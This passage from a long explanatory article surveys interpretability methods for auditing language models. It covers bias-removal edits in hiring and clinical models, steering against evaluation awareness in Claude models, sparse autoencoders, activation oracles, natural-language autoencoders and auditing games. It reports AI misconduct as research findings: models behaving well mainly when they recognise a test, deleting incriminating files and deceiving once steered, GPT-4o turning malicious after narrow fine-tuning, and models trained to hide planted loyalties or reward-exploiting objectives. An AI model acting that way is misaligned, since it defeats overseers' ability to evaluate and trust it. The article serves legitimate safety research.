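| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67 | 75.19 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29 | 76.18 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19 | 69.48 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

The MMLU losses range from 0.10 to 3.71 points, and only the largest would worry most users. The changes in acceptance rates matter more. They were at most 1.8 points in the simple setting, and Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias. That can't easily explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the acceptance rate of White candidates to that of Black candidates would raise the average by 6 points, and closing a gender gap of the same size would add another 6. The edit seems to have made this model more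 lenient towards everyone, which an employer who checked only the gap would miss.

### When the prompt changes

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports less encouraging results. The study tested two small open models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants. Each profile had a few qualifications and a name that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or White applicant. Here the bias mostly ran the other way. In one set of admissions decisions, Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with White names and 49.75% of those with Black names. A midpoint edit does not require knowing which group a model favours, which is useful when studies disagree.

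Nguyen and Tan measured bias by giving the model each set of qualifications under names from all four groups. For each set, they took the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no). They then averaged these over all sets and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the name never changes the decision. The maximum, 50, means the model accepts two groups and rejects the other two for every set of qualifications.

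Instructions to avoid bias worked badly. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in hiring from 8.55 to 20.34. Telling it that fairness was very important made it reject every applicant, which gives a perfect score of 0. Any bias score therefore has to be reported with an acceptance rate.

To find where the models represented race, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace (a set of many directions) instead of computing one direction from averages. Take two applicants, s and t, with different names. The method replaces the part of t's activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of s's, and leaves the rest alone:

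h′ = P⊥h(t) + Ph(s)

Here P keeps what is inside the subspace and P⊥ keeps what is outside. Training adjusts the subspace until the model gives the answer it would have given if t's qualifications had appeared under s's name. This method selects directions by their effect on the decision, whereas a difference in means selects them only by how well they separate the groups. The best subspaces for Gemma produced the intended answer about 85% of the time.

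They then replaced each applicant's activation within the subspace with its average over all races. Gemma's score fell from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring, reductions of 57% and 38%. Deleting the subspace lowered the admissions score further, to 2.60, but made Gemma reject everyone in hiring. Averaging is a many-dimensional version of affine editing, and deleting is ablation, so these results support using a neutral value other than zero.

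A subspace learned from admissions also worked on hiring, where it cut the score from 7.28 to 2.67. It failed when Nguyen and Tan put the admissions profile into a bulleted list instead of running text. After the edit, Gemma accepted between 1% and 5% of each group, down from around 40%. The new prompt also gave the university's acceptance rate as 20% instead of 1%, so the layout may not be the only cause. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging within the subspace reduced the score from 22.32 to 4.83. But averaging the model's whole activation at that layer did nearly as well, so the improvement is weak evidence that the subspace itself matters. The results for LLaMA were weaker still.

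Karvonen and Marks knew of this problem and chose synthetic texts for their directions partly to test whether their edit would still work in a different setting. It did, and several differences between the two studies might explain why their results differ. Karvonen and Marks used models several times larger, one direction for each attribute, and edits at every layer and token. Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer, and their subspace for Gemma took up 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. Such a large subspace probably captures details of the prompt along with race. Deleting 500 random dimensions was also enough to make Gemma reject everyone in the original tasks, which suggests that an edit this large can easily disrupt the model's decisions. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, and a developer who wants to use the edit would have to test it again on its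 own prompts.

### What remains after erasure

A model can still contain the information after the gap closes. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed this for word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. Researchers had developed methods to remove gender from words that should be neutral, such as the names of occupations, and by the researchers' own measures the bias fell substantially. Gonen and Goldberg examined two of these methods and found that the distances between the supposedly neutral words still reflected gender. For instance, two jobs associated with women could remain close together even if neither was still closer to "she" than to "he". They concluded that the methods mostly hid the bias and shouldn't be trusted to produce gender-neutral systems.

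*LEACE* (2023) later made the goal more precise with an exact formula for linear erasure, which makes the average activation the same for every group. Once the averages are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation. When the auditor knows each person's group, a version of the formula subtracts the difference between the group's average and the overall average from each person's activation. If two equally large groups average +3 and −1, it lowers every score in the first by 2 and raises every score in the second by 2. The activation at 2.6 would move to 0.6 rather than to the neutral point, so people within each group keep their differences from one another.

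Even perfect erasure of this kind can leave information about group membership. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank one group above another after their averages become equal. Suppose three women score 0, 0 and 3 after erasure and three men all score 1. Both groups average 1, but the man scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, and a rule that selects scores near 1 would identify every man. The paper also distinguishes equality over the whole population from equality within each category of the task. For example, qualified women might score above qualified men and unqualified women below unqualified men, so the differences cancel in the overall averages. A hiring model applied mainly to qualified candidates could still distinguish women from men.

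Karvonen and Marks's edit does not guarantee that the two groups end up with even the same average, because the rescaled direction no longer points exactly from one group's average to the other's. Suppose the averages differ by (4, 4) and the standard deviations are 1 and 4. Dividing the difference by the standard deviations gives the direction (4, 1), and after the edit the averages still differ by about (−0.7, 2.8). A linear probe might still detect race from the remaining difference. Karvonen and Marks say that they want to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions without necessarily erasing the concepts. More thorough erasure does not always improve control over behaviour. Marshall and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that LEACE did not improve their control over models and in many cases made it worse.

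For a hiring tool, the information left after erasure matters only if it affects decisions, and matched résumés test that directly. But the bias could return through that information when the prompts change, so the result is most reliable for prompts like those in the test.

### Suppressing test awareness

Karvonen and Marks also mention that if a model recognises a behavioural test of bias, an auditor can't easily tell whether it is unbiased or only acting that way for the test. A bare prompt with a warning about discrimination is fairly easy to recognise as such a test. They did not check whether this recognition explains the difference between their simple and realistic settings.

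Alignment researchers worry that in nearly every safety test, the model may behave well because it recognises the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and could not rule out that awareness of being evaluated partly explained the model's low rates of deception. One way to investigate is to find a direction for "this is a test" inside the model, steer the model away from it and see whether the good behaviour continues.

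Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment of this kind, whose main test had 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something wrong and probably get away with it, such as deleting evidence before a compliance check. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them, but in over 80% its output included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. The researchers made four directions by subtraction and also used ten features from a sparse autoencoder. For one of the four, they took the activation on the last token of a prompt describing an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and subtracted the activation for an ordinary conversation. They then steered against each direction at every token.

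All of the directions made the model mention testing less often. Some also led to misconduct, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though most directions produced rates of 1–5% or none. In one scenario the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files. Its original answer had refused to delete them and had not mentioned a test, which suggests that awareness of being tested can affect the model's behavior even when the model doesn't mention it.

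Steering a model strongly enough in any direction might make it behave worse, so the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random features of the same size. These caused a smaller drop in talk of testing and no misconduct. This control is useful, although ten features is a small sample. The effect also depended on the test. In scenarios about sabotaging research, misconduct rose from zero to one or a few cases out of 50, and in scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to steering, and its misconduct rates were sometimes higher than those of the model's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The final version stayed below Sonnet 4's rate of about 11% on the main test.

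Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on test awareness, and offers several explanations. The model may have behaved well because it recognised a test, either strategically or because the thought of a test reminded it of its principles. The steering could also have impaired its reasoning, or made it take every available action without considering the ethics. Finally, the directions might mix test awareness with good conduct, so that suppressing test awareness also suppresses good conduct. The researchers consider this less likely, because the pairs of prompts contain nothing about right or wrong.

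They also looked for the effect without steering. They sampled 1,000 answers from the earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, four of the features distinguished good conduct from misconduct only slightly better than chance. This suggests that these features play a small part in the model's normal operation.

Results for later Claude models have been mixed. On Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and had little effect on other tests, according to Anthropic's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic considered that the model might therefore cooperate with misuse more often in real use than its tests had suggested. But checking whether it is being tested could also be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Thezvi remarks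 that it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is true. On Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, according to longform.social's summary of Anthropic's document, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, which adds that Anthropic had not fully resolved the question before release. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

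Suppression may also be incomplete. Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 against test awareness in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, then checked for remaining awareness with an activation oracle, one of the activation-to-text tools. The model almost never mentioned being tested any more, but the oracle still detected signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. False positives could inflate that share, because a transcript counted if any one of 50 sampled tokens showed such a sign. If the oracle had a 2% false positive rate per token and its errors were independent, about 64% of transcripts would count by chance. The comparison between steered and unsteered transcripts is more informative than the rates, and it showed a substantial reduction in detected awareness.

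Outside researchers can run similar experiments on open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) extracts a direction for test awareness from six of them. It scales the direction to the average size of the model's activations, so a strength of 0.1 adds a vector about a tenth the size of a typical activation. This makes strengths easier to compare between models than the ones used for Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers tuned ad hoc.

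Persona vectors extend the method to personality traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process needs only a plain-language description of a trait. An automatic procedure uses it to collect activations with and without the trait, then subtracts one average from the other to get the persona vector. Developers can subtract this vector to suppress a trait that further training accidentally introduced, or monitor a model's score along it for warning signs of the trait. This saves much of the work of writing examples, but someone still has to think of the trait to look for.

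### The same edit with different conclusions

A single formula covers the edits that give every activation the same score along a direction:

v′ = v + (t − v·u)u

Here t is the target score. In the hiring example, the groups averaged +3 and −1, and t was the midpoint, 1, because neither race is the default. If +3 were instead the average for texts about tests and −1 the average for ordinary conversations, an auditor who wants to see how the model behaves when it does not represent the situation as a test would make the same edit with t = −1. Anthropic's experiments used the additive version, subtracting the same amount at every token. Subtracting 4 would lower a score of +3 to −1, as intended, but would also lower a score of −1 to −5. Some of the change in behaviour could therefore come from activations that had little to do with testing.

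Each auditor draws a different conclusion from the result. Karvonen and Marks measured a gap in interview rates, edited the model and measured the gap again. Because the gap itself was the harm, closing it fixes the problem, at least on prompts like theirs and as long as the edit stays in place. It matters little whether the direction represented race, something correlated with race or a mixture. If it also carried other information, the edit would have side effects, such as the higher acceptance rate of Gemma-3 12B, which an employer could also measure.

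Anthropic made its edit to learn why the unedited model behaves well, not as a remedy, so it matters a great deal what the direction represents. If misconduct rises, the model may behave well only when it recognises a test, or steering may have damaged it. If misconduct doesn't change, the model's good behaviour may be robust, or enough awareness of being tested may have survived to sustain it. Comparisons with random directions and the check on unsteered answers make some of these explanations less likely, but this experiment has no equivalent of the closed gap to settle the question.

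For hidden objectives the inference is weaker still, because steering can create behaviour that a model never had. Nguyen and Tan mention a demonstration in which Anthropic made Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in every conversation by activating features related to it. This didn't show that Claude had been hiding an interest in the bridge. Likewise, if a model starts promoting Russia's interests when an auditor steers it, that alone doesn't show a hidden loyalty. In *AuditBench*, for example, honesty steering produced false confessions.

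An objective may also remain after the behaviour it caused disappears. Suppose an auditor intervenes on a direction in PRISM-4, the model trained to favour Russia, and the model stops doing so in discussions of sanctions. It might represent the same loyalty differently when discussing energy policy, just as Gemma's representation of race seems to have changed with the prompt. A fairness auditor worried about a new prompt can rerun the matched résumés with it, but the auditor of PRISM-4 would have to guess which other conversations the loyalty affects.

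Fairness and alignment research do not always differ in this way. When Karvonen and Marks argue that the models inferred race from colleges, they also infer a mechanism from the effect of an edit. That inference would be weaker if the direction they edited mixed race with prestige, but their claim that the edit reduced the gap would still hold. An alignment researcher who only wants a model to flatter its users less can subtract a persona vector, count flattering replies before and after, and have much the same kind of evidence as the hiring study.

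Researchers can better check whether steering against test awareness works if they already know how the model behaves outside tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trains models to act differently during evaluations. If steering makes such a model behave during a test as it does outside one, the method has worked in that case. However, a model that learned to recognise tests without this training might represent them differently.

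## Sparse features and text descriptions of activations

An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or an activation-to-text tool to look for concepts they can't name in advance, but then has to check whether the SAE feature's label or the tool's description is true.

### How an SAE produces features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature values z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the activation. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the common form:

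z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, stored in W_dec, and its value in z determines how much of that direction the decoder adds. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖² as small as possible. Another form drops TopK and adds a penalty for active features:

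L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Either way, the dictionary can have far more features than the activation has numbers, but only a few are active at a time.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how strongly the text suggests a woman and one for how strongly it suggests medicine. The dictionary has three features: woman (1, 0), medicine (0, 1) and nurse (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly as 3 of woman plus 4 of medicine, or as 5 of nurse. The feature values add up to 7 with the first option and 5 with the second, so the penalty is lower when the SAE uses nurse alone. The woman feature then stays at zero even though the activation scores 3 along the gender direction, so an auditor who deletes that feature to remove gender doesn't change the activation.

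After training, the features are numbered but unlabeled. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and some that don't activate it, then ask a language model what distinguishes the first group. They test the label by using it to predict which new texts activate the feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead trains a model to write a label from the feature's direction alone.

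A single text activates many features, most of them irrelevant to an audit, so the auditor needs to compare activations, for example between two groups of people or between a model before and after some training. The features that differ most are leads. For each one, the auditor reads the texts that activate it, forms a hypothesis about the concept it represents, and tests that hypothesis by steering with the feature.

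### A race feature in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, followed this procedure with two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and public SAEs with about 16,000 features. They ran the models on hospital discharge summaries of patients who reported their race as Black or white. They recorded each feature's highest value in each summary and trained a logistic regression to predict race from these values. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the classifier had to rely mostly on other content.

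In both models, the most predictive feature represented African-American ethnicity. Its value alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It fired on the words "Black" and "African American", and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). But it also fired on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI.

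To test whether the feature affects the models' output, they increased its activation while the models processed 500 summaries of hospital stays. The prompt asked for the patient's race, whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and why. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. None of the explanations mentioned race. When they increased the activation of features for white patients instead, the share fell by 1 point in the smaller model and rose by 9 in the larger.

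Ahsan and Wallace describe this as changing only the patient's race, but that description seems too strong. The feature also fires on gunshot wounds and incarceration, so raising it may suggest violence directly, whatever race the model assigns. In the larger model, "yes" answers rose by 80 points even though the model identified the patient as Black in only 78% of its answers. The comparison with white patients is also uneven, because it used features from later layers and, in the larger model, a steering factor fifteen times as high. A cleaner test would have been to write the race into the summary and ask about belligerence again.

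They next tested whether removing the feature reduces bias. They asked the models to invent 500 patients with a given condition, first normally, then with an added instruction to avoid stereotypes, and then with the feature set to zero. The table gives the percentage of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | Unchanged | With instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 88 | 64 | 46 |
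| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 85 | 71 | 52 |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 99 | 84 | 73 |

Removing the feature worked better than the instruction in every case. This fits an earlier success in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), in which Marks and colleagues reduced an occupation classifier's reliance on gender. According to Ahsan and Wallace, Marks's team inspected the features by hand and removed any related to gender, such as those for pronouns. In 2024, Anthropic also tried steering features to reduce social bias, and reported side effects.

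Inventing patients is a contrived task, as Ahsan and Wallace acknowledge, so they moved on to decisions about realistic cases. In three tasks, the model read a patient's record and judged the risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or uterine fibroids. In a fourth, it decided whether to give pain medication to patients who all needed it. Each case came in a Black and a white version. They measured bias with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

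gap = (Yes − No) for the Black version − (Yes − No) for the white version

All five tested combinations of task and model had a statistically significant gap, between 0.15 and 0.51 in size. The direction varied even within a task, since on the pain medication task the larger model leaned against Black patients and the smaller one leaned in their favour.

This time they removed every feature related to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This had no effect on the gap in three of the five combinations. The gap shrank by 0.05 from 0.51 for uterine fibroids, and by 0.03 from 0.18 for gestational hypertension. Removing race features in five layers instead of one didn't help. A single sentence telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five combinations, though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

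Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in realistic records race is spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. The nurse example shows how information about race could sit in features with medical labels, which would stay active when an auditor deletes the features labelled "race". If the auditor then has to check whether each medical feature actually represents race, the labels are much less useful. The edit that Karvonen and Marks used on hiring models doesn't depend on labels, because subtracting averages captures whatever differs between the groups. That might explain why the edit worked better, but Ahsan and Wallace didn't try it on their clinical tasks.

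### Personas behind broad misconduct

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used the same procedure to look for what changes inside a model when training on bad advice in one narrow area makes it malicious in general, as it sometimes can. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank.

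They ran the original and retrained models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misconduct, and compared the models' activations using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most after retraining. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten that caused the most misconduct while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

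The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around safety training by giving the model a persona. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and decreasing it suppressed misconduct in the retrained models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give it.

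The feature also gave an early warning when Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data. Its activation rose noticeably with as little as 5% bad data, while the behavioural test detected misconduct only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This is close to what alignment auditors hope for from internal tools, since models below those thresholds would have passed the behavioural test.

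Wang and colleagues admit that this was an easy case. They already knew about the misconduct, had prompts that produced it and an automatic grader to count it, and could compare the model with an earlier version. To test how much the method depends on this knowledge, they repeated the ranking using only the training data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, where someone reading the labels might have noticed them. But to find out by steering which of the 100 mattered, they still needed known misconduct to measure.

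### Known concepts and unknown ones

When the concept is known in advance, simpler tools often do better than SAEs. Peng and colleagues summarise two large comparisons. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that read SAE features did no better than ones that read the original activations, even when labels were scarce or unreliable. In the second, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found four methods that detected them better than an SAE, including logistic regression on activations and asking a language model. Prompting and further training also beat SAEs at steering. After results like these, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

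This is roughly what one would expect for detection. An SAE reproduces activations imperfectly, so a probe trained on its features has less information to use than one trained on the original activations.

Peng and colleagues argue that both comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task, because the experimenter supplies the concept and uses the tool to detect it or act on it. They think SAEs are most useful for discovering which concepts matter, as in a study of which concepts in news headlines predict reader engagement. The concept can be as familiar as surprise, as long as the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it mattered. They list fairness and safety audits among the possible uses.

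The clinical study fits this distinction quite well. The SAE revealed an association between race and incarceration that nobody had entered as a label, but a one-sentence instruction was better at reducing bias in realistic tasks. Wang and colleagues also say that they reached an answer faster with SAEs than with simpler methods based on directions.

However, the argument from discovery gives more support to using SAEs to find unexpected causes of a known bias than to using them to find a hidden objective, because a hidden objective can involve an unknown behaviour as well as an unknown concept. The headline study had an outcome to predict, and Wang and colleagues had a grader for misconduct. A fairness auditor usually has an outcome too. With a few thousand interview decisions, the auditor could test which features predict rejection, and might discover that a college's alumni group matters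 without having thought of colleges. The auditor of PRISM-4, the model with a hidden loyalty to Russia, has no such outcome and, without the original Llama model for comparison, has no way to rank the active features.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle lets the auditor ask about an activation directly. It is a copy of the audited model that researchers have trained to accept activations as input along with a written question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert each activation v at a placeholder token in the question. At an early layer, they add it to the oracle's own activation h for that token:

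h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same norm as h, so activations from different layers have a similar magnitude. The oracle then generates an answer in ordinary language.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answers questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate, using activations from the conversation that followed. Others are yes-or-no questions made from classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the point where the activations came from. This last kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text.

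The oracles weren't trained on activations from models with secrets, but they could still identify some secrets. One test used versions of Gemma that act as if the user has a particular gender and deny knowing it. The oracle identified the gender more accurately than the other white-box tools in the comparison. The test measured how well the tools detect concealed knowledge, and it didn't measure whether the models served men and women equally well.

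The main weakness of an oracle is that it nearly always gives an answer. Karvonen and colleagues note that they didn't train it to express uncertainty, so it often guesses when it has little evidence. Its guesses can be plausible because it has other sources of information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes "text inversion", in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and then answers as any reader of that text could. The answer may be correct but reveal nothing about how the audited model interpreted the text.

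*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found signs of this. The oracle often gave the correct reason when a model reconsidered its reasoning, but these correct answers mostly restated words near the activation. When a logic puzzle lacked a piece of information, the oracle couldn't identify what was confusing the model. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own knowledge. It did better on tasks closer to its training, such as detecting subtle steering before the effect showed in the text. The paper describes the limitations as fixable.

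Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule out text inversion by training models on invented facts about 100 fictional people. The prompt contained only a person's name, so the oracle couldn't get facts such as their favourite food or country of origin from the text. It answered about 14% of the questions correctly on the open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy of the open models. The models themselves answered over 80% correctly when asked directly. The oracle therefore extracted some information from the activations, but missed most of the facts the models had learned.

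Text inversion would be a serious problem in a bias audit. Suppose a résumé lists Morehouse, and the auditor asks the oracle what race the candidate is. If the oracle answers "Black", the hiring model may have represented the candidate as Black, or the activation may have contained only the college's name and the oracle may have inferred the race itself. The oracle is a copy of the hiring model, so it would have learned the same associations. The auditor could check how often a model that sees only the résumé's text gives the same answer, but agreement wouldn't show which explanation is right.

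### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that needs no question. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from copies of the audited one. The verbaliser V writes a description of an activation h, and the reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error:

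L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

An SAE has a similar objective but uses a list of feature values instead of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction quality by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it recovers every activation perfectly.

When they started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many fragments of text, with instructions to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions and penalised it for drifting too far from its starting style, which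 raised the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8. The trained verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs for each activation.

These descriptions helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a user who mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. It seemed to have inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers then searched the training data for a cause and found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still in the original language.

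Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated this as a malfunction, but it is close to a demographic bias, because the model treated a user differently based on the native language it inferred. An oracle would probably have been less useful here, because nobody would have thought to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian, and if someone had, the question itself would have suggested the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their own oracles' scores by up to 10%.

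Other tests show that these tools can detect demographic attributes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions mention a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of activations on English essays reveal which of nine native languages the writer speaks. Like the oracle test on gender, these tests measure whether a tool can recover the attribute, not whether the model treats people unequally because of it.

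### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about the Korean Joseon dynasty, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes. However, they could check only claims about the text, and an auditor mostly wants to know about the model's beliefs and aims, which can't be checked against a text.

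Further training doesn't seem to reduce false claims, whose share stayed about the same while reconstruction improved. The objective rewards a description for leading the reconstructor to the right activation, and a false but related detail can do that. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar tool. From the description alone, Chalnev's system could pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can therefore identify an activation without explaining what it represents, an objection that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes in its title.

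The two models might even develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this in an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what each activation contained. Verbalisers and reconstructors that trained together consistently came to rely on false wording, and two changes to the training didn't prevent it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code that depends on particular words or their order, but weaker evidence against one made of false statements, because a false statement keeps its meaning in translation and the reconstructor can still use it.

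Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some causal evidence that the descriptions reflect more than a code. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about someone who grabs a carrot, and according to the description, it planned to end with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. Researchers use the same kind of check for SAE features. The result supports the description of one plan, so an auditor would have to repeat the check for each claim that matters.

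The tool also requires a lot of computation. Training one for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each activation requires about 500 tokens of description. Auditors may be able to avoid some of this computation by reusing a trained tool. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that a trained tool could still describe a model's activations after light further training of the model, and could help recover the purpose of that training.

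### Missing, misleading and divided features

An SAE may have no feature for the concept an auditor needs. Ahsan and Wallace could not find a middle-layer feature in either model that fired only on white as a race, because the candidates also fired on phrases such as "white blood cell". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same problem when auditing a model with a planted objective, to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers during training. They trained an SAE on general text, and it had features for individual symptoms, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the objective behind them. The descriptions from their natural-language autoencoder mentioned the objective, even on generic prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?"

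A feature missing from an SAE matters less in a bias audit than in a search for a hidden objective. The bias auditor loses a lead but can still measure bias by writing "white" into a patient's record and comparing the model's answers. An auditor looking for a hidden objective may have no measurement besides the SAE's features, and a list of harmless features doesn't show that the model has no hidden objective.

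Labels can also be misleading. One feature in Ahsan and Wallace's study had the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" but fired on heart valve replacements in hospital records. The label came from general text, where people more often replace car parts. Ahsan and Wallace generated new labels from clinical text, and any auditor with enough documents from the relevant field can do the same. Even so, one new label described a feature as being about Russian patients when the feature fired on ethnicity in general.

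Labels are harder to correct in audits for hidden objectives, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to use. Even an accurate label may give the auditor little reason to investigate a feature. Among the ten features that Wang and colleagues found, one responds to understatement and another to first-person narrative, and both can push GPT-4o towards misconduct.

Finally, an SAE may divide one concept among many features. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model on 37 novels by women, mostly from the nineteenth century, and then trained an SAE for each of its eight layers. They tested the features on 665 short prompts about themes such as gender, class and marriage, and found 74 whose strongest association was with men. Some may be the same concept in different layers, but most were fairly weak detectors, and none could represent "male" on its own.

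When a concept is split across several features, a fairness auditor can use matched inputs to check whether removing some of them is enough. In a search for hidden objectives, the split makes the concept harder to notice. Wang and colleagues found several overlapping features for sarcasm, and could recognise them as related because they had already selected them for their effect on misconduct. If a loyalty to Russia were split among features for energy policy, sanctions and diplomatic language, each feature would look like an ordinary topic.

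## Tests on models with planted hidden behaviours

When an auditor reports that a real model has no hidden objective, there is no known answer to check the report against. Alignment researchers get around this by training a hidden behaviour into a model, giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and comparing the auditor's answer with the known one. They call this an auditing game, and often call the models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

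Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the planted objective in the first blind auditing game, in 2025. But people can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to compare many tools. *AuditBench* replaces the people with an AI agent that can play thousands of times.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of their 14 behaviours in four ways, which gives 56 models. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations in which the assistant showed it, and the other half from invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of the models admitted the behaviour as soon as someone asked, so the researchers trained them further not to confess, in either a weaker or a stronger form. After this, the models trained on documents still confessed more often than those trained on conversations.

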